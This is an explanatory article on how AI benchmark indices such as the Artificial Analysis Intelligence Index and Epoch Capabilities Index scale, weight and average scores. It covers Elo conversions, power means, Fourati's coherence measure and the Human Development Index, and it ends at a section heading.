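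Stanford HAI explains that a value of 105% means 5% better than the baseline. This is 5% of the human score, not 5 percentage points, so if people score 80, a model at 105% scores 84. The highest possible value depends on how many mistakes people make. A perfect model would be at 125% if people score 80, but only at 105% if they score 95. If people score 95, a model that makes half as many mistakes scores 97.5, or 102.6% of the baseline, which looks like almost no advantage.

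An index that sets 100 percent at human performance still needs a zero point. On a four-option test where people score 70% and a model scores 60%, the model reaches 86% of the human baseline. If we subtract the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores, it reaches 78%.

### Turning a rating into a percentage

Some tasks have no answer key. In AA-Briefcase, another component of the Intelligence Index, models produce the kind of documents a business consultant might write. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task and pick the better one or call it a tie. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, a method from chess in which a player's rating depends on whom they beat. It also converts each model's results on a checklist of requirements into simulated contests, so that a single rating covers both the comparisons and the checklist.

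An Elo rating has no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis chooses both. It sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to a rating of 1000 and converts every rating with the formula (Elo − 500) ÷ 2000, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 500 or less becomes 0%, 1000 becomes 25%, and 2500 or more becomes 100%.

GPT-5.5's 25% on AA-Briefcase shows where its Elo rating falls between the limits set for zero and 100 percent, not how much of the work it did or how many of its documents were good enough. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If that applies here, a model would have to win about 5,600 comparisons against GPT-5.5 for every one it lost to score 100%, and a model that won only one in 19 would score zero. Artificial Analysis could have chosen other limits just as easily. On GDPval-AA, a separate benchmark, it fixes a DeepSeek model's rating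 at 1600. If it had fixed GPT-5.5's rating at 1600 on AA-Briefcase and kept the same formula, GPT-5.5 would have scored 55% for the same work.

The limits may also change. Artificial Analysis keeps the component stable by freezing a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, but says it may update the formula as models improve. If it raised the upper limit from 2500 to 3000, the score of a model rated 1500 would fall from 50% to 40%.

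Dividing one Elo rating by another has a similar problem. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.4% on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on pairs of answers. The ratings were 1,503 and 1,454, a gap of 49 points, which is 3.4% of 1,454. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating on the leaderboard would not change any prediction of which model would win, but the lead would become 49 out of 454, or 10.8%.

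### Attempts, crashes and partial credit

Besides setting the floor and ceiling, someone has to decide how to calculate the raw score. GDP.pdf tests whether models can answer questions about long professional documents. Artificial Analysis gives each model five attempts at each of the benchmark's 100 tasks, and the headline score is the share of those 500 attempts that meet every criterion for the task. There are 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A model that met 12 of 13 criteria on every attempt would score zero. Artificial Analysis also reports the average share of criteria met, which would be 92% for the same model.

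A legal summary with one serious error may be useless, which favours all-or-nothing grading, but partial credit is better at showing that a model is improving.

An attempt can also fail because the company's server doesn't respond. On GDP.pdf, errors and missing attempts score zero. If a model passes 300 of 500 attempts and 20 others crash, it scores 60%. Leaving out the crashes would give it 300 ÷ 480, or 62.5%.

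Marking a problem wrong because the run failed usually has little effect on a model's score. Epoch AI marked 10 of 290 FrontierMath problems wrong for Google's Gemini 3 Pro after at least ten retries had failed, and leaving them out would have raised its score from 38% to about 39%. The effect may have been much larger for xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4, where 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had also solved the other eight, which is unlikely.

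Some models can't attempt every question. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 include images, and Artificial Analysis grades text-only models on all 1,000. A model that answered 60% of the text questions correctly and none of the image questions would score 43.7%. Grading this way is reasonable for a measure of overall ability, but the score would mislead someone who only needs a model for text.

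When a model attempts the same problems more than once, its score depends on which attempts count. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4 of FrontierMath and reported the results in *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The model solved 6 of 48 problems (13%) each time, but not the same six. Its score is 8 problems (17%) if either attempt can succeed, and 4 (8%) if both must.

Google DeepMind uses the strict rule in Humanity's First Exam, a new test of easy questions in which a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. A model with a 98% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try would get about 90% of them right five times in a row. Epoch AI is more lenient in its capabilities index. When it has tested a model at several effort settings,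 it uses the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

To compare these rules, suppose a model attempts each of ten tasks twice, and each task has four criteria. On four tasks, both attempts meet all the criteria. On two tasks, one attempt meets all four criteria and the other meets three. On three tasks, each attempt meets two criteria. On the last task, both attempts crash.

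| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that meet every criterion | 10 ÷ 20 | 50% |
| The same, leaving out crashes | 10 ÷ 18 | 55.6% |
| Partial credit | 14.5 ÷ 20 | 72.5% |
| Partial credit, leaving out crashes | 14.5 ÷ 18 | 80.6% |
| Tasks on which either attempt meets every criterion | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Tasks on which both attempts do | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Attempts that meet every criterion, if people manage 80% | 50 ÷ 80 | 62.5% |

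### GPT-4 and GPT-5 under other rules

The next table keeps the ten domain scores behind the AGI Score and changes only what earns zero or full marks.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 27% | 57% |
| A domain counts only with 10 out of 10 | 0% | 20% |
| A domain counts fully with 5 or more, otherwise not at all | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4's total counts as zero | 0% | 41.1% |
| 8 out of 10 earns full marks in every domain, with no extra credit above 8 | 33.8% | 65% |
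| The same, with extra credit above 8 | 33.8% | 71.3% |

The last two rows show what would happen if the well-educated adult in the definition of AGI scored 8 in each domain. GPT-5 scores higher than that in general knowledge, in reading and writing, and in mathematics. Without a cutoff at 100%, it would get 112.5% in general knowledge and 125% in each of the other two. This surplus would add 6 points to its overall score, even though it still couldn't store long-term memories.

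## Weights and averages

Once every component is on a common scale, most publishers combine them with a weighted average. They multiply each component's score by its weight, which is the share of the total it can contribute, and add the results.

### The weights of the Intelligence Index

In version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis divides each category's quarter of the total among two or three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows how many index points a model gains by getting one more task completely right.

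| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Consulting projects with thousands of source files | 15% | None fixed (uses a rating) |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office work in simulated apps | 5% | 0.008 |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 0.11 |
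| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks on a command line | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on a command line | 15% | 0.21 |
| | CritPt (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for not making things up | 0.003 for accuracy |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10% | 0.01 |

One CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions or about 33 office tasks. CritPt and HLE-Diamond each have a 10% weight, but CritPt has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000.

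In early November 2026, Raschka (2026) recorded the category scores of Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral. They were 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Each counts for a quarter, so the total is:

0.25 × 40.6 + 0.25 × 18.9 + 0.25 × 13.0 + 0.25 × 31.7 = 26.05

The rebuilt total almost exactly matches the official total of 26.0. Raschka warns against rebuilding totals this way because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index, while the rating on its website can keep changing. Knowledge work contributes 10.2 of Mistral's 26 points, and science contributes 3.3.

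The category scores are weighted averages too. FrontierCode has 15 of the 25 points for coding, so it makes up 60% of the coding score, and Terminal-Bench makes up the other 40%.

### Which work counts for most

Models run code or shell commands in benchmarks that make up 65% of the index, although the coding category counts for only a quarter. Besides the two coding benchmarks, these include Terminal-Bench-Science, which takes place on a command line, CritPt, which comes with a tool for running code, and AA-Briefcase, whose main tool runs shell commands. A model that is bad at using a computer through typed commands will probably lose points in three of the four categories.

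A weight can also reflect how far the publisher trusts a test. In its announcement of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it was giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which AI companies can't easily train their models to pass. Such tests make up 60% of the index in version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). FrontierCode has one and a half times the weight of Terminal-Bench, perhaps partly because its tasks are private and Terminal-Bench's are public. The difference needn't mean that Artificial Analysis considers changing open-source software that much more important than the tasks in Terminal-Bench.

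Other publishers base their weights on the economy. According to *llm benchmarks*, a personal web page that compares and combines indices, the Vals AI Index weights three sectors by their contribution to US GDP. Finance contributes about $2 trillion and law about $360 billion, so finance counts more than five times as much as law. This rule is simple and leaves less to the publisher's judgment, but it makes the index more useful to an investor than to a lawyer.

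Artificial Analysis also offers separate indices for particular kinds of work. According to its *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the finance and legal indices use the same five benchmarks, all from the main index. A model's finance and legal scores can therefore differ only if the two indices weight those benchmarks differently or use different questions from them.

### Nominal and effective weight

A component's nominal weight is the weight the publisher prints. Its effective weight is its share of the differences between models' totals, which also depends on how much the models' scores on that component vary.

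Suppose one benchmark has a weight of 50% and every model scores between 48 and 52 on it. Another has a weight of 10%, and scores range from 20 to 80. The first can separate two models by at most 2 index points (half of 4), and the second by up to 6 (a tenth of 60). The second benchmark can therefore have three times the effect on the ranking, even though it has a fifth of the weight.

Each of the ten domains in the AGI Score has a weight of 10%, but they contribute unequally to the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The two models have identical scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, so those three domains account for none of the gap despite having 30% of the total weight. Reasoning accounts for 7 points, or 23% of the gap, and general knowledge for 1 point, or 3%.

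FrontierCode has one of the highest weights in the Intelligence Index, at 15%, but it does little to separate some well-known models. 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 25.5%. DeepSeek's lead over Kimi on FrontierCode amounts to less than 0.4 index points. DeepSeek still has the lowest total of the three, with 32 points against 46 for Kimi and 50 for Gemini. If the other components kept their relative weights, FrontierCode would need a weight of about 87% for DeepSeek to match Kimi. It may separate other models better, since a component's effective weight depends on the models being compared.

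A saturated benchmark has almost no effective weight. If every leading model scores about 95% on a benchmark with a weight of 10%, each gets about 9.5 points from it, and their ranking depends on the rest of the index. Artificial Analysis removed the science benchmark GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because it was saturated.

The choice of floor and ceiling also affects how much a benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis spreads AA-Briefcase's scale over 2,000 rating points, so at a weight of 15% a model needs to gain about 133 rating points to add one point to its total. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of that size would take a model from winning half of its comparisons with a rival to winning 68%. If the scale covered 1,000 rating points instead, the same gain would add two points to the total. AA-Briefcase would then have twice the influence on the ranking, as long as no model scored outside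 the limits, even though its published weight would still be 15%.

Correlations between components also change how much each one affects the total. If models that do well on one command-line benchmark also do well on another, each benchmark reinforces the other's effect. *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) examined six composite indices outside AI, including two university league tables, and found that a component's stated importance was often very different from its actual influence. In many cases, because of the correlations, no set of positive weights could have produced the importance that the publishers intended.

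Giving the components the same spread before combining them partly solves this problem. When *llm benchmarks* adds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to its own composite, it rescales the ECI scores to match the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the other components combined. Otherwise, the ECI's effective weight would depend partly on its arbitrary units. But equalizing the spread magnifies small differences on benchmarks where models hardly differ, and those differences may be due to chance. It also means that every model's score can change when a new model is added.

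### Rankings under other weights

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. When two models have close overall scores but different strengths, their order depends much more on the weights.

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. A hypothetical model could have the same one-point lead by scoring 10 points higher than its rival in coding and 2 points lower in each of three other categories, with all four weighted at 25%: (10 − 2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 4 = 1. If the publisher cut coding to 15% and split the difference equally among the other categories, that model would fall 0.2 points behind. Few readers would consider 15% a less reasonable weight for coding than 25%, so a lead like this is weak evidence that one model is better overall.

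Changing the weights alters scores more easily than rankings. Mistral Large 4 would have 29.0 points if Artificial Analysis gave knowledge work 40% and the other categories 20% each, but 23.4 if science had the 40% instead.

The AGI Score has a wider range because GPT-5's results are so uneven. In the next table, every row after the first gives half of the total weight to the named domains, shared equally, and the other half to the remaining domains.

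| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains equal (published) | 27% | 57% |
| Half for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 36.4% | 68.3% |
| Half for reasoning | 15% | 62.8% |
| Half for the three memory domains | 25% | 48.3% |
| Half for speed | 28.3% | 45% |

These are large changes to the weights, but someone could defend most of them. A psychologist who sees reasoning as the core of intelligence might choose the third row, and a manager who wants an AI to learn a job over several months might choose the fourth.

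### Compensability

Every figure so far in this section comes from a weighted sum, in which a gain on one component can offset a loss on another. Compensability is the degree to which an index allows this.

Suppose one system scores 50 in both reasoning and memory, and another scores 90 in reasoning and 10 in memory. Both average 50. Someone who thinks the second system's poor memory should count for more can use a different kind of average. The power mean is a family of averages that covers the main options. For *n* scores with equal weights, its formula is:

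*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

The formula raises each score to the power *p*, takes the ordinary average of the results, and then takes the *p*th root of that average. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest scores affect the result. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores.

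| *p* | Name | Calculation for scores of 90 and 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | (90 + 10) ÷ 2 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | √(90 × 10) | 30 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10) | 18 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | The lower score | 10 |

The balanced system gets 50 in every row. Under the arithmetic mean, ten extra points in reasoning make up for ten lost in memory. Under the geometric mean, the exchange is proportional, so doubling one score makes up for halving the other. Under the minimum, no gain on another component makes up for a loss on the weakest one.

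When results are moderately uneven, the choice between the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means makes only a modest difference. Mistral Large 4's four category scores, the lowest of which is 13.0, have means of 26.1, 23.7 and 21.5 respectively.

If every domain is at 100%, all these means also give 100%, whatever the value of *p*. Changing the mean can therefore change the scores of systems that fall short of AGI, but not what Hendrycks and colleagues count as AGI.

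Artificial Analysis combines its nine benchmarks with an arithmetic mean, so a model can make up for a low score on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, by doing better on questions that test factual knowledge. Scoring within some of the benchmarks is much stricter. On Terminal-Bench, a model gets no credit for a task unless its work passes every test. On FrontierCode, an attempt scores zero if it fails any check that would stop the software's maintainers from accepting the change, even if the code is tidy.

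### Fourati's coherence measure

In October 2025, soon after the AGI Score appeared, Fares Fourati argued in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that strong results in some areas should offset weak ones in others less than they do in that score. He points out that in people, limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning, and that complex engineered systems are often limited by their weakest part. In his view, a system that fails completely at memory or perception isn't general, however high its average.

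Fourati calculates the power mean for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which is the same as dividing the area under the curve by the width of the range. GPT-5 falls from 58% under the arithmetic mean to a coherence score of 24%, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. The 58% comes from the uncorrected AGI Score table. With the corrected 57%, GPT-5's coherence score is about 23%.

Fourati finds support for his lower figures in other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These scores are closer to his figures of 24% and 7% than to the arithmetic means, but the match is weak evidence. A benchmark's percentage depends on how hard its questions are, so an easier reasoning test would have matched the arithmetic mean. GPT-5's coherence score is also low mainly because it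 has no long-term memory storage, which ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test.

Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks from a Google report on Gemini 3 Pro and found that models with similar averages could have quite different coherence scores. He recommends publishing the arithmetic mean as well, since no single number captures general intelligence.

### What to do with a zero

The geometric mean multiplies the domain scores, so GPT-5's zero in one domain makes its geometric mean 0%, even though it has full marks in two domains and 90% in another. The harmonic mean requires dividing by each score, which is impossible when a score is zero, and mathematicians usually treat the mean as zero too.

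Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a floor of 0.000001. He describes this floor as the smallest detectable competence, or as noise in the measurement. The next table uses GPT-5's corrected domain scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes only the floor.

| Average | No floor | Floor of 0.000001 | Floor of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 57% | 57.1% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 15% | 39% |
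| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0.001% | 8.5% |
| Fourati's average over *p* from −1 to 1 | 22% | 23% | 36% |

The floor hardly affects the arithmetic mean, but it determines the geometric mean. GPT-5 has the same abilities in all three columns. A floor of 0.01 scores it as if it had 1% of the required memory storage, which raises its geometric mean to 39%.

The tests can't show which floor is right. Graders award most marks for memory storage in whole points out of 10, so an ability of one in a million and an ability of one in a hundred would both get zero. If a grader gave GPT-5 a single point, perhaps for notes saved to a file, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from 15% to 49%.

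Even the scale used for the scores can change the geometric mean. Fourati's formula defines scores from 0 to 100, but his published geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 comes from applying the floor of 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the formula's scale, the same floor would give about 10%.

Averaging over many values of *p* makes the result less sensitive to very small floors, as the last row shows. It does this partly by mixing two very different results. With Fourati's floor, GPT-5 averages about 45% over the values of *p* from 0 to 1 and about 1% over those from −1 to 0. The coherence score is roughly halfway between them, so it depends on where the range begins and ends. Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a moderate range, but a range from −2 to 1 would have given GPT-5 about 16%.

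A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90% under the arithmetic mean and about 38% under Fourati's measure. The lower score may be fair for a system that can't remember anything from the day before. It would be harsher for one whose only weakness was speed, but the formula gives both systems the same score because it treats every domain as equally indispensable.

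The measure also magnifies the effect of improving the weakest domain. Fourati simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rises from 0% to 30%. With the corrected table, the arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, to 60%, while the coherence score more than doubles, from 23% to 54%. Such a large jump is appropriate if memory is what prevents GPT-5 from doing most long jobs, but it is a product of the formula if the 30% comes from a lenient grader.

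Splitting a domain into smaller parts makes zeros more common. GPT-5 scores 70% on reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, half marks for induction, and none for adapting to unstated rules, which is worth 1 point out of 10. In his appendix, Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of these five parts, with his floor, is 19%, mostly because of that one zero. He concludes that even 24% is probably too high for GPT-5. One could also conclude that a geometric mean penalizes detailed testing, because testers who divide abilities finely enough will eventually find something a system can't do at all.

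The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either score. GPT-5's coherence score is about three times GPT-4's whether the floor is 0.000001 or 0.01, and about twice GPT-4's under the arithmetic mean.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations had a similar debate over its Human Development Index (HDI), which scores countries by combining life expectancy, education and income, each scaled between a minimum and a maximum. The UN Development Programme used an arithmetic mean from 1990 and changed to a geometric mean in 2010.

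The HDI formula was changed because the old one let a country make up for a given loss of health with the same gain in income, however bad its health already was. With the new formula, a 1% fall in a score lowers the HDI by the same percentage whichever of the three scores it is, and countries with uneven results rank lower than they would have under the old formula.

Zimbabwe came last in the 2010 ranking, with an HDI of 0.14. Its scores were roughly 0.43 for life expectancy, 0.52 for education and 0.01 for income, so an arithmetic mean would have given about 0.32. The income score was so low because Zimbabwe's income per person was $176 a year, just above the UN's minimum of $163. The next year the UN lowered the minimum to $100, a change that alone would have raised Zimbabwe's 2010 HDI to about 0.26. As with GPT-5, one score near zero made the result depend heavily on the choice of minimum.

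In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected that the new formula gave much less weight to long life in poor countries than in rich ones. He calculated how much extra income would raise a country's HDI as much as one more year of life expectancy would. The amount was about 50 cents per person per year for Zimbabwe and nearly $9,000 for the richest countries. A poor country's HDI could rise even if its health system collapsed, as long as its economy grew a little.

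This follows from the geometric mean, which gives the most weight to improvements in a country's lowest score. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, so even a few cents made a noticeable proportional difference. Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi defended the new index, replying that it measures people's capabilities and should not be read as putting a price on life. Even so, the formula determines how much health a government can trade for income without lowering its rank. Ravallion didn't want to return to the arithmetic mean. He thought a different formula could limit compensation without producing such extreme exchange rates, and that the UN should publish whatever rates its formula implied.

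AI indices also determine how much a gain in one ability counts relative to a gain in another. Under the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in memory raises the score as much as a one-point gain in mathematics. Under the geometric mean, if GPT-5 had 1% for memory storage and 100% for mathematics, a small gain in memory would raise the score about 100 times as much as an equal gain in mathematics. Developers trying to raise that score would work almost entirely on memory.

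### Which average suits which question

The choice is easiest when the scores are success rates and the reader has a particular use in mind. For example, the system from the earlier table that succeeds at 90% of reasoning tasks and 10% of memory tasks can be compared with the balanced system that succeeds at 50% of both.

If a user's tasks are separate and split evenly between the two types, both systems complete half the work. The arithmetic mean of 50% is then the right summary, and the weights should match each type's share of the user's workload. A company that mostly wants help with coding can replace the Intelligence Index's 25% weight for coding with its own figure.

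But on jobs that need both abilities one after the other, the uneven system completes 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the balanced system completes 25%, if the steps succeed or fail independently. The geometric mean ranks the systems correctly because it is the success rate that would give the same result if it applied to both steps, which is 30% for the uneven system and 50% for the balanced one. The geometric mean also helps when the ceilings are uncertain. Changing a component's ceiling multiplies every model's score on it by the same number, which can change a ranking based on the arithmetic mean but not one based on the geometric mean, provided that no score reaches a limit.

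If the system can retry each step until it succeeds, the relevant measure is the total number of attempts. On average, the uneven system needs about 1.1 attempts at the reasoning step and 10 at the memory step, compared with 2 at each for the balanced system. The harmonic mean fits this case because a system with an 18% success rate on both steps would also need about 11 attempts in total. A system with a true success rate of zero on either step would never finish, so a harmonic mean of zero is correct.

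The minimum component score suits a reader who needs every ability to reach some standard, such as a hospital that will reject a system if it fails any one safety test. It is a poor way to track a field from year to year because it ignores progress on all but the weakest component. Even for the hospital, a separate pass mark for each component is usually more useful, since remembering a patient's allergies and writing a clear letter may require different standards.

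## Scales with no maximum

A publisher must decide what earns full marks before averaging test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require that decision because it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. Examiners use this method to compare students who took different exams.

### The formula

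Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that an AI model should get on a benchmark as:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability increases. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI rescales raw results to account for guessing and flawed questions before it applies the formula.

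When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, C − D is 0 and the formula gives 50%. A more capable model should score above 50% and a less capable one below it, by an amount that depends on the slope. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
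|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Raising capability from 140 to 150 adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to 145, but it saturates sooner. By the formula, a model at 165 should score about 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML.

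### Linking tests that no model has taken together

Suppose three tests all have a slope of 0.1. A model whose capability is 10 points above a test's difficulty should then score 73%, and one 20 points above should score 88%. Models 10 and 20 points below should score 27% and 12%.

Model A scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the medium test. This places it 20 points above the easy test on the scale and level with the medium test, so the medium test is 20 points harder than the easy one. Model B scores 73% on the medium test and 27% on the hard test. This places it 10 points above the medium test and 10 points below the hard test, so the hard test is 20 points harder than the medium one.

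Model B is therefore 10 points more capable than Model A, and the hard test is 40 points harder than the easy one, although neither model took both. The formula also predicts that Model A would score about 12% on the hard test and Model B about 95% on the easy one.

Real results are never this tidy, and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. From these they estimated 253 numbers, about one for every five scores.

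Item response theory normally works with individual questions. Ho and colleagues had only overall scores for many benchmarks, so they treated each benchmark as a single question. They point out that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers were the same.

### Intervals and the four-benchmark minimum

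The paper's method estimated a single best set of values. The index now uses Bayesian statistics to produce many sets of values, favouring those that explain the scores well. A model's published ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The fit uses only benchmark scores as data and makes no assumption about how capability depends on a model's release date, developer or training compute.

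The fit also allows for noise, which can be greater on some benchmarks than on others. In the formula, noise is greatest when a model's expected score is about 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If results on a benchmark typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when that score is 50%, they typically differ by 6 points when it is 90% and by 2 when it is 99%.

The intervals can be too wide to rank two models with confidence. Epoch AI at one point gave OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6 (interval 133.0 to 138.0) and o1 a score of 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). These intervals don't overlap, so o1 is very probably the better model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3) and o3 scored 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). Their intervals overlap, so o3's lead is much less certain.

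To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Scores outside this range are weak evidence of a model's place on the scale, but the index still uses them once the model qualifies.

### What takes the place of a denominator

Epoch AI has to choose the scale's zero and unit because the fit doesn't determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope doesn't change them either.

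Ho and colleagues chose an easy common-sense benchmark, WinoGrande, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI uses two anchors, models whose scores it fixes by convention:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The next table takes the capabilities from the paper and changes only the convention. The last row uses invented anchors.

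| Convention | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3 | GPT-5 | How much higher GPT-5 is than GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande at 0, with a slope of 1 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.51 | 2.65 | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, GPT-5 at 150 | 125 | 130 | 146.7 | 150 | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30, GPT-5 at 50 | 25 | 30 | 46.7 | 50 | 100% |

The percentages in the last column are meaningless because they depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. For the same reason, GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though its score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. Gaps between scores can still be compared. In every row, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a quarter as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

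Celsius works the same way. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, but a day at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as a day at 10. Statisticians call this an interval scale, meaning that equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured.

The anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes their scores, with GPT-5 at exactly 150. Any uncertainty about the real gap between them is instead included in the other models' intervals. This uncertainty matters most for models far from the anchors. If the gap were really 10% smaller, and nothing else changed, a model at 140 would move up by about 1 point and a model at 166 by 4.

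No ECI score means that AI development is complete or has reached a particular goal. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said that no score corresponded to AGI and that the index had no human baseline. The benchmark results behind a score give some sense of what it means. Epoch AI lists GPT-5, which has an ECI score of 150, as getting 87% on a mock version of the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and 25% on FrontierMath. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an ECI score of 130, got 7% and 1%.

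This conversion is rough, because models with the same ECI can have quite different results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to reason all had ECI scores just above 136, but they got 22%, 38% and 51% on the mock AIME.

The formula has no maximum, but the scale is useful only up to the level its hardest benchmarks can measure. Suppose the hardest benchmark has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1. Models with ECIs of 200, 210 and 220 should score 95%, 98% and 99% on it, so a small amount of noise would hide a ten-point difference in ECI. A model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would have no ECI until someone wrote harder ones.

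### How the pool sets the weights

The choice of benchmarks determines what "general capability" means on this scale. The pool contains 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out those that produce Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues think their own set of benchmarks probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning.

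The benchmarks in the pool don't count equally, though nobody sets their weights by hand. Under the formula and its allowance for noise, the amount a benchmark reveals about a model grows roughly with the square of the benchmark's slope. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much for a model near 145. The amount also depends on the model's expected score. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which the model should score 95% counts about a fifth as much as one on which it should score 50%.

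Weaknesses that all models share therefore have little effect on their scores on a fitted scale. If the ten domains of the AGI Score were benchmarks on such a scale, the zeros that GPT-4 and GPT-5 got for memory storage would only indicate that the memory storage benchmark was very difficult, and would have almost no effect on either model's score. Speed, on which the two models tied, would also have little effect.

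The ten domains couldn't produce a scale by themselves, because only two models have published results. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, general knowledge rose from 8 to 9 and working memory from 2 to 4. If GPT-4 is at 125 and GPT-5 at 150, the formula fits both changes exactly when general knowledge has a difficulty of about 82 and working memory about 160. But it fits them equally well with GPT-5 at 175 and slopes half as steep. Many models with overlapping results are needed to determine how the gaps compare.

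### Epoch AI's case for the index

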